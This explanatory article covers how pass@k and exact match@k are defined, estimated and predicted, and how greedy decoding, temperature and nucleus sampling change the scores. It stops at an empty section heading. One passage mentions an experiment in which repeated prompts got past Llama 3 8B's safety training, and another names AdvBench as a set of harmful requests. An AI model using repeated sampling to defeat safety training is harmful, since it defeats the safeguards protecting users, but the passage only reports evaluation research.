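# Pass@k and exact match@k: how decoding settings and the number of outputs change the score

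## What do pass@k and exact match@k measure, and how are the outputs produced?

Pass@k and exact match@k measure the share of benchmark problems that a language model solves when given k attempts at each. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is right. For pass@k, an attempt is right if it passes a check, usually a set of unit tests that run the generated program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For exact match@k, or EM@k, an attempt is right if it equals a reference answer written by the benchmark's makers.

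Pass@k and exact match@k depend on both the model and the decoding rule, which turns the model's probabilities into text. The same model can therefore score quite differently under two decoding rules.

### From probabilities to text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever text it has generated so far, a model computes a raw score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the raw scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of a complete output y for a prompt x is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

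$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A model defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs, including working and broken programs. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against describing this as predicting "the next best word". The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and choosing one is a separate step.

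*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with raw scores 3, 2 and 0. This example can illustrate most of the decoding rules.

**Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token, in this case a. It involves no randomness, so in principle every run gives the same output. That output is not necessarily the most probable one overall, because the most probable first token can lead to less probable continuations. Random sampling may also rarely produce it. If the leading token has probability 0.45 at each of seven steps, sampling produces the greedy sequence only about once in 270 attempts (0.45⁷ ≈ 0.0037).

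**Temperature** (T) applies when the next token comes from a random draw. It divides every raw score z before the softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

At T = 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are. Lower values sharpen the distribution and higher values flatten it, as the toy vocabulary shows:

| Token | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 0.547 |
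| b | 2 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.331 |
| c | 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.122 |

As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, so greedy decoding is often called "temperature 0" even though the formula is undefined at T = 0. At any positive temperature, every token has some chance of being selected.

**Nucleus sampling**, or top-p, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from them. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, tokens a and b together reach 0.965, so c drops out and the other two rise to 0.731 and 0.269. Temperature is usually applied first, so at T = 2, a and b reach only 0.878 and c stays in. Aboulalaâ explains the reason for removing unlikely tokens. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token output will almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of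 the output has to continue from it.

**Beam search** searches for outputs with high overall probability. It extends several partial outputs in parallel, keeps the b most probable at each step (b is the beam width), and returns a ranked list. With b = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding. It suits tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output. According to Aboulalaâ, builders of conversational systems have largely abandoned it because the most probable text is often short, repetitive or bland.

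The k in pass@k is the number of complete outputs. It is separate from the k in top-k sampling, a decoding rule that draws each token from the k most probable ones, so an evaluator can measure pass@10 using top-k sampling with k = 50. Some papers also use k for the beam width, such as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026).

### The two metrics

Suppose a benchmark has N problems, and the model has produced outputs y₁ to y_k for problem i. Let r_i be the reference answer to that problem. The two scores are

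$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \le k} \mathbf{1}[y_{ij} \text{ passes the check}] \qquad \text{EM@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \le k} \mathbf{1}[y_{ij} = r_i]$$

where **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 as soon as a single output succeeds, so further successes on the same problem add nothing.

When the k outputs are independent random draws, these observed scores have a simple expected value. Write p_i for the success probability on problem i, the chance that one output is correct under the given decoding settings. All k draws fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so the expected score is the average over problems of

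$$1 - (1 - p_i)^k$$

The same expression holds for EM@k, with p_i as the chance of producing the reference answer.

A short coding problem asks for a Python function that returns a list with every element increased by 1. It comes from HumanEval, the benchmark that made pass@k standard. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the success probability of their 12-billion-parameter model Codex on this problem as 0.9. On a second problem, which asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions, the figure is 0.17. On a third, which asks for a function that undoes a simple cyclic encoding of a string, it is 0.005. The formula then gives the following chances of solving each:

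| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase each element by 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum of odd elements | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Undo the cyclic encoding | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average (expected pass@k) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The easy problem is as good as solved after a few draws, and almost all the later growth comes from the harder two.

For exact match, suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?", the reference answer is "Canberra", and the model returns, in this order, "Sydney", "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra". The first output is wrong. The second is correct but does not equal the reference, so it also fails unless the evaluator strips the extra words before comparing. Without that step, the problem counts as unsolved at k = 1 and k = 2, and as solved at k = 3.

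### Two meanings of "k outputs"

The formula with (1 − p_i)^k assumes that each output is drawn independently at random. Many researchers instead take the first k entries of a ranked list. In *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation* (2022), for example, the k predictions are the k most probable sequences from a beam search of width k, for k = 1, 3, 5 and 10. Both procedures produce "k outputs", and a results table often doesn't show which one was used.

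Ranked lists and independent random draws can give very different scores for the same model. For example, a model might assign probability 0.5 to one wrong program, 0.3 to the only correct program, and the rest to other wrong programs. A list ranked by probability puts the correct program second, so it fails at k = 1 and always succeeds from k = 2 on. Independent draws succeed with probability 0.3 at k = 1, 0.51 at k = 2 and about 0.97 at k = 10. Random drawing therefore does better with one output, and ranking does better with two. Ranking does better at k = 2 partly because its entries are all different sequences, whereas random draws can repeat the same wrong program.

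Even pass@1 is ambiguous. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines pass@k using independently sampled outputs but reports pass@1 from one greedy output per problem. In the example above, greedy decoding would very likely produce the wrong program and score 0, while a random sample would score 0.3 on average. Greedy decoding also makes larger values of k pointless because all k outputs are identical.

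### From matching text to running tests

Before researchers routinely ran generated code, they mostly compared it with a reference program. They checked for an exact match or computed BLEU, a machine translation metric based on overlapping word sequences. These comparisons can penalize correct code because programmers can write the same program in many ways. *SPoC* (Kulal et al., 2019) gives the example of "if (b)" and "if (b == true)", which do the same thing when b is a Boolean variable but are different strings.

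Kulal and colleagues collected 18,356 C++ programs with test cases and a line-by-line description of each in plain language. Their system used beam search to propose up to 100 translations of every line. It then combined these into whole programs and tried them in order of decreasing probability until one passed the public tests or it had compiled and run B programs. The result counted as a success only if it passed a separate set of hidden tests, and the metric was called "success rate at B". With B = 100, the best method solved 44.7% of the test programs, compared with roughly 25% for the single most probable translation.

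Chen and colleagues, working at OpenAI, credit pass@k to Kulal and colleagues but changed what k counts. Kulal and colleagues took candidates in order of probability, while Chen and colleagues draw k outputs at random, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.95. The metric has therefore had more than one meaning from the start. The earlier system also had to choose one program using only the public tests, whereas pass@k gives credit if any of the k outputs passes the grading tests.

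HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems, each with a function signature, a description and an average of 7.7 unit tests. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their training data covered a large part of GitHub, which already contains solutions to many published programming exercises. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one output each and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues also scored the Codex outputs with BLEU, which measures text overlap, and found that programs that failed the tests often scored higher than programs that passed. This is fairly direct evidence against using text overlap instead of running the programs, though it comes from one model and one benchmark.

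### Where pass@k stands in 2026

HumanEval no longer separates the best models. *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), puts frontier models at or above 95% on HumanEval and on MBPP, a companion set of 974 short tasks, and attributes most of the remaining errors to flaws in the datasets. The exact scores are less certain, because the review's latest figures for both benchmarks are consensus estimates. OpenAI's own results table, *simple evals*, which stopped adding new models in July 2025, lists its o3 model at 88.4% on HumanEval with high reasoning effort. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score, and gives HumanEval as a familiar example. A model that scores 95% with one output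 can gain at most five points from more attempts, so pass@k at larger k has little left to measure either.

Stricter tests have extended HumanEval's usefulness only for a time. HumanEval+ adds about 764 test cases per problem to catch programs that pass by luck, yet *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review from October, treats it as a legacy benchmark, now useful only for connecting new results with old ones. Small open models can still improve on the original HumanEval. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that a 16-billion-parameter model scores 45.2% on pass@1 and considerably higher on pass@8.

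Pass@k is also used for other tasks, such as formal theorem proving, where a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean and a program checks every step. A theorem counts as solved if the checker accepts at least one of the first k attempts, which *TheoremBench* (2026) describes as the usual way to score such models. Because the checking is automatic, k can be very large. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 93.03% at k = 2048 on MiniF2F, a set of olympiad-style problems, compared with 92.2% for an earlier open model at k = 8192. On PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, the same system solves 59 problems at k = 64 and 93 at k = 2048.

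Those attempts are independent restarts, but k does not always count restarts. In the main setting of *CAM-Bench* (2026), pass@32 is the share of problems solved within 32 successive turns, in which the model repairs its previous attempt. Because later attempts depend on earlier ones, the formula for independent draws does not apply. Other provers search a tree of partial proofs, and their budgets are given as the number of states or expansions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, concludes that such budgets generally cannot be converted to a common pass@k.

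The other large use is for agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or operating business software. Here an output is one complete run. Because a user normally needs the one run to work, evaluators often report pass^k beside pass@k. Pass^k is the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed, and its expected value for each task is p_i^k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates both metrics from ten runs on each of 500 tasks, and *Claw-Eval* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on performance and pass^k as a lower bound. The two can differ widely. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test on 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20, estimated from its success rate on each task, was only 17.60%.

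In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe agent evaluations that mistakenly count the unit tests of a single run as separate outputs. If a run passes 4 of its 10 tests, a random choice of five tests includes at least one pass with probability 0.976, which the software reports as pass@5. A run that passes 2 of 5 tests scores 1.000, though neither run solved its task. Jiang and colleagues measured the inflation on simulated agents in their own test harness, so it remains unclear how many published scores contain the error.

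## How is pass@k estimated, and how far can a small sample be trusted?

For independent random draws, the expected pass@k is the average over problems of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, where p_i is the probability that a single output solves problem i. Evaluators cannot observe p_i directly, so they draw n outputs for each problem, count the correct ones (c), and estimate the score from these counts. They estimate EM@k the same way, but count outputs that match the reference answer instead of outputs that pass the tests.

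### Equal pass@1, unequal pass@k

On a hypothetical benchmark with two problems, model A always solves one and never solves the other, while model B solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With two attempts, model A still scores 0.5, because a second attempt doesn't help it on either problem, while model B scores 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. At k = 10, model B reaches 0.999 and model A is still at 0.5.

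For k = 2 the effect of the spread has an exact form. If μ is the mean of the p_i (which is pass@1) and Var(p) is their variance across problems, then

$$\text{pass}@2 = 1 - (1 - \mu)^2 - \text{Var}(p)$$

For larger k the formula is more complicated, but the effect has the same direction because 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds much more to pass@k than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. So among models with the same pass@1, the one with the same success probability on every problem has the highest pass@k.

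A benchmark's pass@1 alone does not determine its pass@k. Codex's success probabilities on three HumanEval problems are 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which average 0.36. Putting 0.36 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.99 at k = 10, but the average pass@10 over the three problems is 0.63.

### The unbiased estimator

The most direct way to estimate pass@k is to draw exactly k outputs per problem and record whether any of them passed. This is right on average, but each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw more outputs than they need (n = 200, for k up to 100) and ask a counting question. If someone picked k of the n outputs at random, how often would the pick include at least one correct output? There are C(n, k) possible picks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The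 estimate for one problem is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass}}@k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. With n = 10 outputs, c = 2 correct ones and k = 5, there are 252 possible picks, of which 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778.

This estimator is unbiased: over many repetitions of the whole experiment, its average equals the true pass@k. The reason is short. Any k of the n independent outputs are themselves k independent outputs, so each pick fails with probability (1 − p)^k, and so does the average over all picks. Chen and colleagues prove it by algebra. Write q for 1 − p. The count c follows a binomial distribution, so each value of c has probability C(n, c) p^c q^{n−c}. The proof then needs one identity:

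$$\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{k} = \binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{c}$$

Both sides count the ways to pick c correct outputs and k failures from n outputs. Multiplying the failure term by the probability of c, and using the identity to cancel C(n, k), gives the expected failure term:

$$\sum_{c} \binom{n-k}{c}\, p^c q^{n-c} = q^k \sum_{c} \binom{n-k}{c}\, p^c q^{(n-k)-c} = q^k$$

The sum that remains after q^k comes out is the total probability of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, which is 1.

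The binomial coefficients become enormous. With n = 10,000 and k = 5,000, C(n, k) has about 3,000 digits, far beyond what ordinary floating-point arithmetic can hold. Most factors cancel, however, and leave a product of c terms:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}}@k = 1 - \prod_{j=n-c+1}^{n} \left(1 - \frac{k}{j}\right)$$

If n − c is smaller than k, every pick of k outputs must include a correct one, so the estimate is 1. In the example with n = 10, the product is (1 − 5/9)(1 − 5/10) = 0.222, so the estimate is again 0.778.

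The proof requires independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it does not cover the ranked outputs of a beam search or the attempts of an agent that sees its earlier failures before trying again.

### Why the observed pass rate gives a score that is too low

A tempting shortcut is to take the observed pass rate c/n and put it into the formula, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. This "plug-in" estimate is biased downwards. Suppose the true p is 0.2, so that the true pass@5 is 0.672, and an evaluator draws n = 10 outputs. The possible results are:

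| Correct outputs (c) | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 0.006 | 1 | 0.990 or more |
| Expected value | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

When c is 2, the plug-in estimate is exactly right and the unbiased one is too high, but on average the plug-in estimate is too low by 0.079.

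Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repeated outputs. The plug-in formula gives the chance of success when someone draws k times from the pool of n outputs, putting each one back. The same output can then come up twice, and a repeat adds no new chance of success. The effect of spread also explains the shortfall. For k = 2, the expected plug-in estimate for a single problem is 1 − (1 − p)² − p(1 − p)/n. The last term is the variance of the observed pass rate, and it lowers the score just as real differences between problems do.

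Since this term shrinks as n grows, the plug-in score depends on the number of outputs drawn. For p = 0.2 and k = 5, its expected value is 0.594 with n = 10, 0.632 with n = 20 and 0.664 with n = 100. Drawing 100 outputs instead of 10 therefore raises the score by seven points on average, for the same model on the same problem. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that some of the bias remains even when n is more than five times k. The unbiased estimator has the same expected value for every n ≥ k, so scores taken with different n are comparable, although those from fewer outputs are noisier.

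The main problem with the plug-in formula is its bias, not its variance. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, also rejects the formula, but for excessive variance. In the example above, the plug-in estimate has a standard deviation of 0.273, compared with 0.289 for the unbiased one, and Chen and colleagues likewise report that the unbiased estimator can vary slightly more when n is small. For a single problem, the plug-in estimate even has the smaller mean squared error. The bias becomes a problem when scores are averaged. Over 164 problems like this one, the standard deviation of either score drops to about 0.02, while the bias stays at 0.079.

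### The noise that remains

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one experiment, but drawing more outputs than k reduces its variation. With p = 0.2 and k = 5, the standard deviation of the estimate for one problem falls from 0.469 with n = 5 outputs to 0.289 with n = 10. *QuestA* follows the rule that n should be at least 2k, and Jiang and colleagues also list a reasonably large n relative to k among the conditions for a stable estimate.

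The noise in the estimate also depends on k, even when the outputs are the same. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) derives a variance of p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^{2n} at k = n. For p = 0.2 and n = 10, the standard deviations are 0.126 and 0.310. Ten outputs on such a problem therefore estimate pass@1 much more precisely than pass@10.

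The estimate is least reliable on hard problems. Each Codex output for the cyclic-encoding problem is correct with probability 0.005, so the true pass@100 is 0.39. With n = 200, there is a 37% chance that no output is correct, and the estimate is then 0 for every k. There is also a 37% chance that exactly one is correct, which gives a pass@100 estimate of 0.5, the closest it can get to the true value. In the remaining cases the estimate is 0.75 or more.

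These errors partly cancel across a benchmark, so the number of problems matters too. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) shows the usual calculation of the standard error, s/√N, where s is the sample standard deviation of the estimates for the N problems. Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, s can be at most about 0.5. For HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is then at most 0.04, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±8 points. For a competition set of 30 problems, the standard error can reach 0.09, and the interval ±18 points.

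More outputs per problem cannot remove all of this. Part of s comes from the random draws and shrinks as n grows. The rest comes from real differences in difficulty between problems, and only more problems reduce its effect. Those differences don't matter for a claim about these 164 problems, but they count as error in a claim about Python problems of this kind in general, since another 164 problems would have given a different score.

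Adding and subtracting two standard errors is also less reliable on small benchmarks, because it depends on the central limit theorem, an approximation for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred problems. For pass@k, the paper recommends a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats a model's average success probability as unknown and infers it from all the problems together. The paper leaves open how best to build a conventional interval for pass@k.

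*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes ranking models by the average score of an output instead of by pass@k. It estimates this average by Bayesian methods, attaches a credible interval (a range that contains the true value with a stated probability), and draws more outputs until the intervals are narrow enough. It treats two models as different only if their intervals do not overlap. On recent mathematics competitions, these rankings stabilized after far fewer outputs than rankings by pass@k. That is a good reason to prefer the method for finding which model gives better single answers, but the method doesn't show what 100 attempts will achieve.

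The checker can also add noise. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that 34 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, had "flaky" tests, which could pass and fail the same program on different runs. They ran those tests 11 times and took the majority verdict. More attempts make the problem worse. If a wrong program passes 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 wrong programs will pass.

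### Predicting pass@k beyond the number of outputs

The unbiased estimator is undefined for k larger than n, since a pool of 16 outputs has no subset of 1,000. Yet people often want to know the result for large k, for example when a developer asks how often a model will produce something dangerous across millions of conversations.

Sixteen outputs per problem are not enough to estimate pass@k at much larger k without further assumptions. A problem with p = 0 and one with p = 0.001 look almost the same after 16 attempts, because the second also has no successes 98% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the first is still unsolved, while the second has been solved with probability 0.63. The counts from n outputs per problem depend only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n across problems, so two benchmarks can match on all of these averages and still have different pass@k when k is larger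 than n.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) derives 95% bounds on pass@k for n = 16 and k = 1,000 (a "rollout" is one output). It combines an exact interval for proportions with Jensen's inequality, the general statement of the concavity argument. In 20,000 simulated evaluations, with success probabilities taken from records of at least 10,000 outputs per problem, the bounds contained the true value every time. They are therefore probably wider than a 95% guarantee requires, but unlike a single predicted number, they don't depend on an assumption about how success probabilities are spread across problems.

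Brown and colleagues supplied the most popular assumption. They drew 10,000 outputs per problem on four benchmarks of mathematics and code, and 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite. Scores kept rising across the whole range. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% at k = 1 to 7.1% at k = 10,000. On the MATH benchmark, Pythia-160M, which is smaller still, went from 0.27% to 57%. Brown and colleagues found that a power law described most of the curves well:

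$$-\log(\text{pass}@k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

with constants a and b that depend on the model and the benchmark. They fitted the curve to 40 points spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The fit was visibly poor for formal proofs on MiniF2F-MATH. It was also a description of data they already had, since they fitted the curve over the same range in which they judged it.

The power law is surprising because the chance of failing every attempt on a single problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power of k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this exponential fall problem by problem, using the data of Brown and colleagues, and explained how the average failure rate can still follow a power law. After k attempts, the model has very likely solved the problems with p well above 1/k and very likely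 not solved those with p well below it. The share of unsolved problems is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks like (1/k)^b, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the failure rate falls as a power law, k^{−b}, if the density of success probabilities p behaves like p^{b−1} near zero, and that this condition is also necessary under mild assumptions. When b is below 1, hard problems are concentrated near p = 0. If every problem had the same p, the failure rate would fall exponentially with k. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected pass@k would be 1 − 1/(k + 1), so the failure rate would follow a power law with b = 1 at large k.

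The fitted exponents for the Pythia models on MATH run from 0.19 for the smallest to 0.37 for the largest, so halving the left side of the power law takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest. The account also covers an exception, Llama 3 8B, which did not follow a power law in an experiment where the "problem" was to get past a model's safety training with repeated prompts. Every prompt succeeded within the 10,000 attempts allowed, so there was no large group of near-impossible cases to slow the curve down.

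### Why power laws mislead on small budgets

To predict pass@k from a small sample, researchers commonly estimate it for every k up to the sample size n, plot the results on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues identify several problems with this method. The points are not independent evidence because they all come from the same counts. For a single problem with at least one success and one failure, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others. The points also have different variances, which ordinary regression doesn't account for. The straight line assumes a power law, which some benchmarks don't follow. Where a power law does hold, it holds only for large k, which a small sample doesn't cover.

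They illustrate the last point with a failure rate made of two terms:

$$1 - \text{pass}@k = \frac{A}{k^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{k^{\beta}}$$

where A is larger than B but α is also larger than β. The A term dominates at first and then dies away. With A = 0.7, α = 1, B = 0.2 and β = 0.1, for example, the failure rate is 0.90 at k = 1 and 0.23 at k = 10. A straight line through those two points predicts a pass@1000 of 98.5%. The true value is 89.9%. In the experiments of Kazdan and colleagues the regression often predicted pass rates above 100%, which they had to cut back to 100% before they could compare it with anything.

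Their own method skips the curve and fits the spread of the p_i directly. It describes the spread by a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β (unrelated to the exponents above). Depending on the parameters, the probability can pile up at either end or peak in the middle. The chance of seeing c_i correct outputs among n_i on a problem is then

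$$\Pr(c_i \mid n_i) = \binom{n_i}{c_i} \frac{B(c_i + \alpha,\; n_i - c_i + \beta)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}$$

where B(·,·) is the beta function, a standard integral. This is the beta-binomial distribution. The method finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and from them computes

$$\text{pass}@k = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\; \beta + k)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}$$

for any k. Two beta distributions with the same mean show how much depends on the fit. With α = 2 and β = 6, the mean success probability is 0.25 and pass@10 is 0.85. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, the mean is again 0.25, but most problems are either very easy or very hard, and pass@10 is only 0.51. Even at k = 1,000 it has reached only 0.80.

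Schaeffer and colleagues had already tried fitting the spread of pass rates first, after sorting the observed rates into bins. Kazdan and colleagues found that this binning puts too much weight on hard problems, which makes predictions at large k too low. Working with the raw counts avoids the bins and allows a different n for each problem, so the samples can be divided among problems more efficiently.

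At large k it hardly matters whether an easy problem has a success probability p of 0.25 or 0.75, because the model will solve it either way. Kazdan and colleagues therefore always draw the next output for the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. They support this by calculating that the variance of the plug-in estimate is smallest when the number of outputs for each problem is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^{2k−1}. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so for k = 100 the problems with p near 0.005 need the most outputs.

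They tested the method on existing records of 10,000 outputs per problem, covering 100 to 200 problems each from CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They used a small part of the records to predict scores for k up to 1,000, then compared the predictions with the scores from all 10,000 outputs. In the main comparison, each method had 10,000 outputs in total, or about 100 or fewer per problem. The new method was the most accurate across models and benchmarks, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.

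This is good evidence for the package as a whole, but weaker evidence for concentrating on hard problems, because Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly separate that effect on the real data and relied on simulations to show it. One of those simulations drew the p_i from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the fitted model was bound to suit it. They also acknowledge that even unlimited data would not make the prediction exact if the p_i don't follow a beta distribution, and that success probabilities much below 0.0001 cannot be detected with 10,000 outputs.

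### Problems that the model cannot solve

A beta distribution gives zero probability to p being exactly 0, so every fitted curve approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Real curves may level off below that. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. Llama 3 70B solved every sampled problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, except one about bets on horse races, for which the benchmark's reference answer was wrong. The model can be marked correct on that problem only if it makes the same mistake.

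Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half the problems had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0, so the true score levels off at 50% as k grows. When they spread the outputs evenly over the problems, their method predicted too high a score, because a few failures are not enough to tell impossible problems from hard ones. The prediction fell to the right value much sooner when they concentrated the outputs on unsolved problems.

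Another remedy is to include a lump of impossible problems, with success probability p = 0, in the model of how p varies across problems. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, compare several such models. Each uses the whole benchmark to set a prior, a starting guess about any one problem's p, and then updates it with that problem's counts of successes and attempts. A problem with no successes in five attempts thus gets a small positive p if most of the others are moderately easy, and a value nearer zero if many others also went unsolved. On CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval, the lump at zero was most informative where many success probabilities were close to zero. Verine and colleagues also propose ΔPass, a diagnostic for whether further attempts are likely to help, and caution that its meaning depends on the fitted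 prior.

Fitting a prior to a handful of attempts is difficult because counts vary by chance even when all the underlying success probabilities are equal, so the fit has to separate real variation from chance. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on agents that improve over successive versions, fits a beta prior to the pass rates of several candidate versions on the same task. When the counts varied less than chance alone would produce, the fitted prior shrank to a single point, as if all the versions were equally good. In simulations where they really were equal, about half the runs showed a spurious spread. The paper therefore limits how narrow the prior can become.

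### Predictions hold for one set of decoding settings

Every p_i in these calculations is the success probability under particular decoding settings. Brown and colleagues used T = 0.5 for formal proofs, T = 0.6 for MATH and GSM8K, T = 0.6 with top-p = 0.95 for CodeContests, and T = 1.6 for SWE-bench Lite, which they chose after trying four temperatures on 50 of the test problems. A different temperature would change the p_i, and therefore their spread, the exponent b and the fitted α and β. Nucleus sampling can also make a problem impossible, because removing unlikely tokens can reduce the probability of every correct program to exactly zero, whereas plain sampling at a positive temperature leaves each of them some chance. A curve fitted at T = 0.6 therefore predicts what more attempts at T = 0.6 would achieve, and an evaluator who changes the temperature has to draw new outputs and fit the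 curve again.

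## How do temperature and nucleus sampling change pass@k?

When the outputs are independent draws, temperature and nucleus sampling affect pass@k only by changing p_i, the probability that a single output solves problem i. Changing the settings usually raises p_i on some problems and lowers it on others, and k determines which changes matter more.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B. On each, the model's first token commits it to a correct route or a wrong one, and we assume for now that it carries out either route without error. At T = 1, it takes the correct route with probability 0.8 on A and 0.1 on B.

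Dividing the raw scores by T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T, so T = 0.5 squares them. On A, odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the correct route become 16 to 1, which gives it a probability of 0.941. On B, odds of 9 to 1 against the correct route become 81 to 1, which gives it a probability of 0.012. Greedy decoding always solves A and never solves B.

| Setting | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
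|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.558 | 0.853 |
| T = 1 | 0.450 | 0.575 | 0.826 | 1.000 |

Greedy decoding is best with one output and worst with any larger number. Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 raises the success probability on A by 0.141 and reduces it on B by 0.088, so pass@1 rises. At k = 10, the gain on A adds almost nothing because ten draws at T = 1 already solve A almost every time, while the chance of solving B drops from 0.651 to 0.115.

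### Why the best temperature rises with k

A small change in p_i changes that problem's expected pass@k by about k(1 − p_i)^{k−1} times that change. At k = 1 this factor is 1 for every problem, so equal changes in p_i count equally. At k = 10 and T = 1 it is 3.87 for B and about 0.000005 for A. As k grows, the score depends more on the problems that the model rarely solves, and a higher temperature is more likely to help on those.

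For a single token v, the effect of temperature has an exact form:

$$\frac{d \ln P_T(v)}{dT} = \frac{\bar z_T - z_v}{T^2}$$

where z_v is the token's raw score and z̄_T is the average raw score under the current probabilities. Heating makes a token more likely if its score is below that average, and less likely if it is above. A correct answer to a hard problem usually contains both kinds of token. At one or two real decisions it needs a token that the model does not favour, and everywhere else (closing brackets, variable names, the rest of a formula) it needs the favourite.

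When outputs are drawn independently, raising the temperature improves pass@k only on problems where it makes a correct output more likely. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity, since outputs differ more from each other at higher temperatures and pass@k requires only one of them to be correct. This explanation is right but incomplete, because variety among wrong outputs does not raise the score.

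The two-route example also leaves out the harm that high temperature can do. In that example, raising T to 2 would give B's correct route a probability of 0.25, and pass@10 would reach 0.97. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point. Suppose that after choosing a route the model must write 100 more tokens. At each step one token is right, 1,000 wrong tokens each have a probability of one in a million at T = 1, and a single wrong token ruins the program. The chance of a wrong token at each step is then 0.1% at T = 1, 1% at T = 1.2, 9% at T = 1.5 and 50% at T = 2. The chance of writing all 100 tokens correctly falls from 0.90 at T = 1 to 0.37 at T = 1.2, and to less than one in 10,000 at T = 1.5.

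### What truncation adds and what it removes

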